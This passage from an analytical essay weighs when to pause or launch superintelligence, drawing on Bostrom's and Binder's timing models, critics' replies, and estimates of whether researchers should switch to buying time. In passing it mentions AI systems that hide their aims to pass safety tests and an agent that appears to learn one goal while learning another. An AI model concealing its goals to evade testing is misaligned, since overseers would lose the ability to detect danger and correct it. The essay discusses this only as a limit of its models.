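This can seem perverse, since it implies that people should launch a very dangerous system because they are bad at making it safer. It follows from the assumption that everyone alive will soon die anyway. Someone who expects alignment to be very hard and cares only about existing people would conclude that a modest delay is useless. Most advocates of very long halts do care about later generations.

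### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds features that move the date earlier or later. One is a discount rate, by which people value a year of life less the further away it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years after a successful launch are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 ordinary years about 18, so the launch-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Much of the case for accepting a huge risk therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as next year.

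He also lets life after a successful launch be better as well as longer, which favours launching sooner. This effect is limited because once the possible gain is very large, the main aim is to survive to enjoy it, and waiting for a safer launch still helps with that. Finally, he lets people value extra years less when they already expect many, which makes them more reluctant to gamble. The table shows his results for a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 10% a year.

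| Assumptions | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 11.3 years |
| Same discount, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| Same discount, and life after launch is ten times as good | 4.1 years |
| Same discount, life twice as good, and people dislike gambling | 8.4 years |

A higher discount rate can also shorten the best wait. When life after launch is twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

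All these figures are averages, and the best launch date varies from person to person. In the basic model, someone with ten years left to live should want a launch within about a month, even at a risk of almost 50%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom adds that poor, sick or unhappy people have less to lose from a launch and more to gain. If governments give extra weight to the worst-off, as many theories of fairness recommend, the best date moves earlier. A person who thinks that a life of about seventy years is already complete would want a much later launch, since the old would gain little and the young could lose a lot. Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that extra years seem less valuable in old age mostly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might end.

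### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Like Nardo, Bostrom expects it to speed up when researchers can work on the finished system. He then expects it to slow down as the easier problems run out. In one scenario, research lowers the risk by 10% a year for the five years before AGI arrives. The rate then rises to 70% a year for three and a half months, before falling to 25% for a year, 10% for five years, and 2% after that.

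Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls to about 30% by the time AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for 1.3 years, until the fast progress ends, by which point the risk is about 15%. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause after AGI arrives lasts between a few months and a few years. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI and then slow down before putting it to full use.

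The "swift" half of this advice is less secure than the "slow" half. If people could also choose when AGI arrives, the best plan in this scenario would be to get it at once, study it for about four years, and launch at a risk of nearly 20%. But the model assumes that research on the finished system would go just as fast without the previous five years of building tools, training people and learning what to test. Anthropic's 24-hour trial, in which hurried staff missed the worst behaviours, suggests that preparation matters a lot. The model also assumes that rushing doesn't make the first AGI more dangerous or shrink the lead that makes the pause possible.

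Another version of the model replaces the fixed pause with tests. Nobody knows the true risk at first, but more dangerous systems are more likely to fail a test. Developers launch early after several passes and keep working after failures. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 years to three and cuts the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In a scenario where AGI is available immediately, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk, but people are better off on average. The model leaves out systems that hide their aims, which could pass every test and be launched early.

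The best length for a pause depends on people's ordinary death rate. If progress against ageing didn't depend on superintelligence, fewer people would die while waiting, and a longer pause would make sense. If the death rate dropped to that of healthy 20-year-olds when AGI arrived, the best pause in the five-year scenario would grow from 1.3 years to 6.1. The best pause would be shorter if weaker AI systems made the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to make biological weapons. Bostrom thinks a sudden rise in the death rate is more likely than a sudden fall, since new medicines take years to test and distribute.

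### How a pause can backfire

These calculations assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom warns that, in practice, an attempt to delay AI could leave the world worse off than either launching or waiting. People might pause too early, decide it was pointless, and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. If the rules exempted national security, militaries might do more of the work, with less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. If campaigners failed to get a pause and no disaster followed, others might stop listening to their warnings.

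A pause might also never end, because the officials who decide when to resume could always prefer to wait a little longer. If the decision always belonged to healthy people with decades to live, each new group could have its own reasons for delay. Enforcing a worldwide ban would also require a strong system of control, which could outlast the need for it and become oppressive.

The kind of pause affects which of these dangers apply. A leading company that uses up its lead by pausing creates no new authority and cannot pause for long. An international ban could last much longer, and for the same reason it is the most likely to become permanent. Bostrom sees a possible middle course if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced when dangerous systems are near. Both sides could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

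He gives no probabilities for these failures, so we can't tell from the list whether a particular pause is a good idea. Several of them are also reasons to design a pause well. A fixed end date, for example, makes a pause less likely to become permanent, but it also limits how long researchers can keep working if they find that the system is unsafe.

### Counting everyone who might live later

An earlier model, Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), uses the impersonal view. According to Bostrom's summary, it compares the danger of launching superintelligence with the background risk that another catastrophe happens first. In this model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the yearly background risk.

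The rule comes from a short calculation. Suppose there is a chance h each year that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, ends civilisation, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. After t years of waiting, the chance of a long future is

e^(−ht) × (1 − P).

Waiting helps as long as the chance of a successful launch, 1 − P, grows by a larger proportion each year than h, the yearly background risk. If the launch risk P falls at a constant rate k, waiting helps until P reaches h/(k + h). This is the same as the person-affecting formula, with the background risk in place of the ordinary death rate and no deaths after success. The two views therefore differ mainly in which yearly danger they include, and the size of that danger greatly changes the answer. The next table again uses a starting risk of 50% and k = 0.1, with invented background risks.

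| Yearly danger that counts | Risk at launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's own death, 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| End of civilisation, 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| End of civilisation, 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| End of civilisation, 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

The person-affecting and impersonal views diverge most when safety research is slow. If research lowers the risk by only 2% a year, the best choice is to launch at once under the person-affecting model, but to wait almost 120 years under the impersonal model with a background risk of 0.1%. This is probably why people who expect alignment to be very hard, and who care about later generations, can call for a halt of many decades without contradicting themselves.

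Most people probably hold a view between these two. In a LessWrong reply to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader recalculated the best launch dates for people who would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer for later generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best date for existing people is eight months away, and the sacrifice moves it to 11 years away. Existing people would then expect 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. An immediate launch was no longer best in any case in Bostrom's table of delays, and every date moved back by at least four years.

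The reader also found a misprint in that table. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, it lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

### The critics and Bostrom's answers

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects strongly to Bostrom's paper. He thinks most people, if asked what risk of death in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and name no figure, so counting years of well-being ignores what they want. He also notes that the paper never mentions consent, and thinks nobody should launch superintelligence unless at least a solid majority of the world's population agrees.

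Häggström fears that politicians or company leaders will use Bostrom's paper to justify racing, though Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one moral view. Häggström points out that some cases favour launching at once even with a 95% risk of disaster, but this happens only when future years are not discounted and safety does not improve at all. At that risk, if safety progresses by just 0.1% a year, waiting 17 years is better than launching at once.

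On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint, that a calculation of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a sounder view, like a party in a parliament, and that it is useful to see what each part implies. He also thinks that the wish to protect children favours a later date for advanced AI and the wish to save ageing parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He agreed that the wish for humanity to continue would need a separate analysis.

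The commenter habryka went further, arguing that the view was not worth analysing in this way. He said that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments already put little weight on people who have not yet been conceived. For example, they spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change, and they leave large debts for later generations to pay. Another commenter cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the plainest way, did not rate extinction as uniquely bad.

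Habryka replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. That seems right, and even a little concern for them changes the recalculated dates a lot. A politician who would give up only a small part of present citizens' prospects for later generations should still reject most of the immediate launches in the model.

Another critic drew on a footnote in which Bostrom allows that the risk could instead mean the expected share of people who die. In the launch-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares about humanity's future should prefer it, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may be morally different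 from allowing a technology to advance, even if the expected numbers match. He added that some people care about inequality in the final outcome as well as in people's chances.

The models also assume that a launch either kills everybody or gives everybody a long, healthy life. One LessWrong commenter thought it more likely that a few powerful people would control the AI and use it to dominate everyone else. If so, safety research alone would not remove the danger, and a longer wait would help only if people used it to decide who should control the AI.

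## How do the returns on research and on policy compare?

In 2022, Larsen and colleagues proposed that 40–60% of alignment researchers work on buying time, when they thought only about 20% were doing so. They proposed 20–40% for people who recruit for the field, up from about 10%.

Besides campaigning for a pause, they counted outreach as buying time, such as arranging for safety researchers to talk to people who build advanced models. They also included designing tests that would show a company its new model was dangerous, and running experiments that showed theoretical problems happening in practice, like Lauro Langosco's demonstration that an AI agent can seem to learn one goal while learning another. They expected companies to slow down if their leaders were worried and had practical steps to take.

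### The argument from a few exceptional researchers

Larsen and colleagues thought that the best alignment researchers might be more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who delays advanced AI by a year gives the best researchers an extra year to work, which could be worth far more than the median researcher's own research.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, and 20 of them each get 75 times as much done as any of the others. Those 20 do about 60% of the work. If 500 of the others left to work on buying time, the field would lose about a fifth of its output, compared with about half if the 500 were chosen at random from the whole field.

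The argument therefore depends on identifying which researchers could be exceptional. Larsen and colleagues said that 6 to 12 months of trying often shows whether somebody has a reasonable chance of being exceptional, but that it is extremely hard to tell who will be among the top tenth of junior researchers. They wanted people with promising ideas to stay in research, and mainly hoped to redirect people who had tried for a long time without finding one.

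One commenter doubted that buying time depends any less on exceptional people than research does. Influence tends to go to people who already have some, so a few well-connected people might be responsible for nearly all the delay.

The group roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 quality-adjusted hours of research. That is a modest advantage, but they thought the estimate was too low because it did not account for exceptional researchers.

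### How much delay is enough?

A commenter called Emrik, replying to Larsen and colleagues, put the comparison into one line. Suppose an average researcher has n years left before transformative AI arrives. By doing research, this person adds n researcher-years of work. By delaying AI for m years, the same person gives m extra years to each of the p people doing research. Buying time is better if

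m × p > n.

With five years left and 1,000 researchers, m has to be more than 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days.

| Years left | Researchers who can use the extra time | Delay one person must win in those years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 | 6 days |
| 5 | 600 | 3 days |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.8 days |
| 15 | 1,000 | 5.5 days |
| 5 | 40 | 46 days |

The last row is about the size of one company's safety team. It applies if the delay lengthens early crunch time and nobody outside the company can study the model.

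These figures look small because they are for one person. If 100 people in a field of 600 spent the same five years buying time, they would have to gain ten months in total to break even. Lifland's estimates of the effect of Anthropic's November measures suggest how hard that is. He thought the six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days, so one person in a field of 600 would need all the credit for the delay in order to break even. A fifth of the credit for the 14-day wait before a new model does AI research would be enough, if the company keeps to it, and so would a twentieth of the credit for a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

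Credit is also hard to assign. Accidents prompted both of OpenAI's pauses, but years of warnings about such accidents may have made the company more willing to pause.

Emrik later became less optimistic about the idea but still thought it promising.

### A hundred to one

On the Effective Altruism Forum, another commenter reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The commenter reasoned that about 300 people were working on alignment and perhaps 30,000 were trying to make AI more capable, so buying time should be about 100 times less efficient on average than alignment research. A person would have to be about 100 times better at delaying AI than at research to justify switching.

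One reply was that the number of people advancing AI cancels out of the comparison, because a larger number makes both research and delay less likely to succeed. An average worker among 300 does a three-hundredth of the research, so they break even if they delay AI by a three-hundredth of the time they spend trying. The first commenter answered that the number still matters for delay. Every large company will probably adopt a safety method that is cheap and easy to install, but persuading people to stop building AGI gets harder as more of them have a stake in it.

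The two calculations are compatible. Emrik's inequality shows how much delay a person needs, while the forum commenter was asking how much a person can get. Suppose somebody's efforts cancel out the work of q people for n years, among C people advancing AI. If progress depends on the number of people, this delays AI by about n × q/C years. Putting that into the inequality gives

q > C/p.

With 30,000 people advancing AI and 300 working on safety, q has to be more than 100. Persuading one capabilities researcher to leave for five years would delay AI by about an hour and a half, but the researcher doing the persuading would need a delay of six days to break even.

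Nobody could plausibly persuade 100 people to quit their jobs every five years, so individual persuasion is a poor way to buy time. But a rule can slow a company of thousands without changing anyone's career, and a few people might get one adopted. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an average person's efforts would make such a rule noticeably more likely.

Another participant thought that only about 30 people were really advancing alignment and 3,000 were really advancing AI. On these numbers, there are still 100 people advancing AI for each of the 30. The other 270 alignment researchers would give up little by leaving research, and each would have only about 11 of the 3,000 to persuade or hold back.

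### Newer head counts

All these numbers were guesses. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives a better count for safety by listing organisations and estimating how many people each employs. It puts the field at about 600 full-time technical staff and 500 non-technical staff, such as policy researchers, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Part of the increase comes from counting more organisations.

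Readers thought the list still missed people. It lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another pointed out that each update had also raised the figures for past years, which suggested the true number might be 50–100% higher. A third reader estimated that the number of people advancing AI was growing by 30–40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff.

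The table uses these figures to update the forum commenter's ratio. The 30,000 remains a guess from the original exchange.

| Assumption | People advancing AI | Technical safety staff | People each person must cancel out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 guesses | 30,000 | 300 | 100 |
| 2025 safety count, no growth in capabilities staff | 30,000 | 600 | 50 |
| 2025 safety count, capabilities staff up 35% a year for three years | 74,000 | 600 | 123 |
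| As above, with 50% more safety staff than the list shows | 74,000 | 900 | 82 |

Company staff numbers don't settle how the returns on research and policy compare. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), Anthropic's workforce grew from roughly 940 people in December 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. That is about 132 employees for each of the 40 safety staff on the 2025 list, but the 5,300 includes everyone who sells or supports the products. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, found that sales and related jobs made up 31% of Anthropic's open positions and 28% of OpenAI's. It also warns that staff counts are not comparable between companies, because Google's AI division leaves out support workers whom OpenAI would include.

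The ratio is therefore probably between 50 and 150, close to the 2022 guess. It will mean less as AI agents do more of the research, since a company can replace a departing engineer with more computing power. This substitution doesn't weaken rules that limit computing power.

The counts also allow a rough check on whether the field followed the 2022 advice. Non-technical staff now make up about 45% of the total, but much of their work is not meant to delay anything. Only about 80 people work for organisations that the list classes as advocacy groups. About 100 more, counted as technical, work for organisations that test AI models for danger, a kind of work that Larsen and colleagues called buying time. Together, the two groups make up 16% of the field. Including all the policy researchers raises the share to about 55%. One commenter objected in 2022 that, under such a broad definition, nearly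 half of the alignment community was buying time.

### How many people should switch?

Emrik's inequality compares one person's choices, but the answer changes as more people switch, because fewer researchers remain to use the extra time.

Suppose the field has five years left, and would win K years of delay if everybody worked on buying time. If each person wins an equal share and a fraction f of the field switches, the research done is proportional to

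(1 − f) × (5 + fK).

This is largest when f = (K − 5)/(2K). The fraction never reaches a half, however large K is.

We can use this to check the 2022 proposal against the group's estimate that each hour spent gains 1.5 to 5 hours. If that ratio held for everyone, and the gain was all in time rather than quality, K would be between 7.5 and 25 years. The best fraction would then be between 17% and 40%, which only just reaches the bottom of the proposed range.

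However, this assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If it multiplies progress by only the square root of two, taking people out of research does less harm. The best fraction is then (K − 2.5)/(1.5K), or between 44% and 60%, almost exactly what they proposed.

The weak point is K, because a delay of 7.5 years is far more than campaigners have achieved so far. If the whole field could win only a two-year delay, nobody should switch under either assumption. The comparison counts only researcher-years, so it leaves out the reasons for valuing late time more highly and the benefits of making companies more cautious.

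### Adjusting for risk and for the kind of time

Most people who try to delay AI fail, so the inequality should use the expected delay. In a field of 600 people with five years left, a person meets the three-day requirement with a one in 120 chance of delaying AI by a year, or a one in 20 chance of delaying it by two months. Few people could say whether their own chance of getting a law passed is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

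If doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by only the square root of two, one extra researcher adds half as much as the average researcher, and the delay needed to match that work falls to a day and a half. But research can benefit everyone too. An idea or tool that makes all 600 researchers 0.5% more productive for five years adds 15 researcher-years, three times as many as an average career over that period. Matching it would take nine days of delay. One commenter pointed out that a good alignment idea can also take time to spread, so it may be worth more the earlier it appears.

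The value of the time also varies. Under the invented figures used earlier for a month three years from now, a month of late time was worth 5.2 months of today's work, and a month gained by an early delay was worth 1.7. A person would then have to win only about half a day of late time, or about nine days if only 40 people can use it. With an early pause, the person would have to win more than four days if only five months of every twelve survive the rebound, as in Gan's model.

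Finally, trying to buy time can speed AI up. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of delaying AI by two months and a 4% chance of bringing it two months closer. The expected delay is 3.6 days, slightly more than the person needs. If the chance of backfiring is 6%, the expected delay drops to 2.4 days and the person should do research instead. Most people could not tell a 4% risk from a 6% one, so someone whose estimate is near the break-even point has no good reason to switch based on this calculation.

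### Which efforts do harm?

habryka, who debated Bostrom's paper on LessWrong, thought in 2022 that the world would be much worse off if many people followed the advice to buy time. Telling people how powerful and dangerous AGI will be seems mostly to make them want a part in building it. Talented people who joined AI companies to gain influence had mainly helped to build AI faster. Political campaigning also tempts people to exaggerate, and young people who spend their first years persuading others may never learn to think clearly about the problem. habryka was nevertheless considering this kind of work personally, and thought a small number of suitable people should do more of it.

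A critic who debated the plan with Larsen gave the example of Elon Musk, who became worried about AI and then helped to found OpenAI. The critic thought this had plausibly harmed humanity's chances more than all other efforts to spread the warning had helped them.

Another commenter, TW123, agreed that inexperienced people shouldn't rush into AI strategy but thought habryka undervalued safety culture. A company whose staff look for unseen failures and report bad news quickly is safer whether or not it slows down. These habits also don't make it lose ground to a less careful rival.

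The most detailed objection came from the reader who thought that about half the projects on the group's follow-up list would do harm if done badly. This reader, a researcher at one of the large AI companies, expected them to be done badly if many people took them up. The researcher had asked at least 19 people to make the case for working on AI risk, and only two gave an argument without a clear flaw. Fairly often, people had no good answer to the suggestion that future models might simply keep doing what users want, as models at the time mostly did. The researcher guessed that about 50 people in the world could make the case well, or perhaps 20 if they had to write it down in advance.

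On this view, mass outreach would at best spread false beliefs that happened to favour caution. Public demonstrations of AI failures carry a similar risk, since the most popular demonstration will probably not be the most accurate. Larsen and colleagues had warned that many of their projects needed extremely good execution to work.

This objection applies strongly to large numbers of people doing public outreach, but much less to a few experts drafting a rule or testing a model. One reply was that the 17 people who failed might learn to make the argument in a few months. Another was that a general sense that the risk is real may help, even if most people cannot defend that view in detail. The researcher worried that people with only a vague sense of the risk might choose the wrong precautions, such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons while companies continued to build more general models.

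### Should the work happen inside companies?

The same researcher recommended joining the companies' own safety and governance teams for the other half of the list. Members of these teams know which standards are practical and can talk to their colleagues without breaking secrecy rules.

Insiders may have gained influence since then. On 2 October 2026, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a rebellion within OpenAI and Anthropic. The article appeared a week after news of OpenAI's second pause and eight weeks before Anthropic's delay, but the timing doesn't show that the researchers caused either.

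The researcher's argument for joining a company leaves out a drawback. An insider can press an employer to slow down, but one company gains little by slowing alone, and its staff are badly placed to persuade rivals or write laws that bind their employer. The researcher's advice works better for safety standards and testing than for agreements between companies.

The critic who debated Larsen suggested that people, whether inside or outside AI companies, should start by naming who they want to make which decision, such as whether to publish a method or deploy a model. Larsen agreed that this would achieve more per hour, but still thought it useful to inform ordinary employees. He imagined an employee who sees a model's ability rising dangerously fast during training, stops the run and warns the company's leaders. The leaders then agree with a rival to pause. In 2022 both men thought OpenAI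 had roughly a hundred employees, few enough to talk to one by one. Anthropic now has 5,300, and the critic doubted that organisations with more than about a hundred people often reason well.

### A method has to exist, and somebody has to use it

Coordination policy can help even if it doesn't delay anything. Suppose avoiding a catastrophe requires two things: researchers find a safety method that works (chance r), and the company that builds the first dangerous system uses it (chance c). The chance of success is

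r × c.

The chance of success is r times c, so the gain from raising either one by a point depends only on the size of the other. If r is 30% and c is 50%, the chance of success is 15%. Raising r by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to that, and raising c by one point adds 0.3. Research is therefore the better use of effort, unless the same effort would raise c by at least 1.7 times as much as r.

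| Chance that a method exists | Chance that the builder uses it | Gain from one more point of existence | Gain from one more point of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 0.5 points | 0.3 points |
| 30% | 20% | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
| 80% | 50% | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 50% | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |

People who expect alignment to be easy should therefore put more into coordination, because an alignment method will probably exist but somebody may fail to use it. People who expect alignment to be very hard have little reason to work on getting companies to adopt a method that probably won't exist.

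Larsen and colleagues justified buying time partly by saying that most of the danger comes from not having a solution. But that doesn't by itself mean that finding one helps more than getting it adopted. In the same proposal, they guessed that if OpenAI or DeepMind built AGI within a few years, it would have about a 20% chance of using each of several known safety measures. If the chance of adoption, c, is 20%, most failures come from having no method as long as the chance of finding one, r, is below about 56%. But an extra point of c helps more than an extra point of r whenever r is above 20%. So when r is between 20% and about 56%, raising adoption by a point helps more, even though most of the danger comes from having no solution.

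We don't have a good measure of c yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from Anthropic's October filing that the company would not slow down on its own. He read it as willing to admit outside evaluators but wanting the other steps to apply across the industry. He also thought Anthropic played down in the filing how much it would give up for safety. A month later Anthropic did delay its next model alone, but only by six weeks. A company might use a safety method that delays it by six weeks but refuse one that delays it by a year.

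For the same reason, the two chances aren't independent. Researchers who make a safety method cheaper raise c as well as r, since companies are more likely to adopt it. An agreement can also raise both. If it gave researchers enough time to raise r from 30% to 35%, and made companies readier to use the result, raising c from 50% to 60%, the chance of success would go from 15% to 21%. That 6-point gain is half a point more than the two changes would add separately (2.5 and 3 points).

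### Comparing a hundred people's work

The next table compares what 100 more people could add in the five years before a dangerous system appears. It assumes that r starts at 30% and rises by five points each time the total research done in that period doubles, and that c rises by five points each time the number of people working on coordination doubles. Both rules are invented, and the second has less support than the first.

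| What the 100 people do | Gain in success if c starts at 50% | Gain in success if c starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Research, joining 600 others | 0.56 points | 0.22 points |
| Coordination, joining 500 others | 0.39 points | 0.39 points |
| Coordination, joining 80 others | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |
| Win a three-month delay | 0.18 points | 0.07 points |
| Win a two-year delay | 1.2 points | 0.49 points |

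The comparison depends heavily on how many people already do the work. The 500 non-technical staff include forecasters, academics and officials enforcing existing laws. If only 80 people are trying to get companies or governments to act together, 100 more would more than double the effort and might achieve about three times as much as they would in research. This assumes the new people are as good as the current ones and don't do harm, which critics of mass outreach would dispute.

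In the table, buying time beats research only if the 100 people gain more than ten months. The value of c must also be high, because someone still has to use the methods that the extra time produces. Buying time is therefore the best option when research progresses steadily, companies are likely to use the results, and there is a real chance of a long delay. If c is low, the 100 people should first try to raise it.

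The formula leaves out one way to avoid a catastrophe, which is for people not to deploy the dangerous system at all. Larsen and colleagues thought this might be the main benefit of good tests. Let h be the chance that people hold back when no working method is in use. The chance of success becomes

r × c + h × (1 − r × c).

If r is 30%, c is 50% and h is 10%, success has a 23.5% chance. Raising h by one percentage point adds 0.85 points to that chance, compared with 0.45 for r and 0.27 for c. This is why people who expect alignment to be very hard prefer a treaty to more research. But a refusal to deploy counts only while it lasts. A company that holds back for three months and then deploys has only bought time, and a refusal that lasts for decades is probably far harder to get than a one-point increase in r or c.

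### Personal fit

These calculations are for average people, but few people are average at both research and policy, and differences in ability can matter more than all the other factors. In the hypothetical field with 20 exceptional researchers, a median researcher with five years left breaks even by delaying AI for about 18 hours, while an exceptional one would have to delay it for 55 days.

Larsen and colleagues thought alignment research needed people who can think abstractly, work without much structure and tolerate confusion for a long time. For work on buying time, they wanted people who can design experiments, build on others' ideas and communicate well. A commenter objected that the second list describes a good empirical machine-learning researcher, and that the field needs such people to turn theoretical ideas into working methods. Another commenter thought that anyone who could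 be persuaded to change careers by one blog post was probably a poor fit for high-stakes strategy work.

The supply of people has also changed since 2022. A spring 2026 review of AI safety hiring projected that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates that year, several times the number of technical staff on the 2025 list. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Organisations struggle to find experienced people to supervise these juniors, so an extra beginner may add little, while someone who could manage ten of them may add a great deal without being an outstanding researcher.

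The same review had less reliable information on policy work, but it reported a shortage of experienced political operators and of people who understand both AI and government. Such people are hard to train quickly. Some posts require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree, and many require living in Washington or Brussels. A researcher who already has these advantages gives up much less by leaving research than a colleague who would have to spend three of the remaining five years acquiring them.
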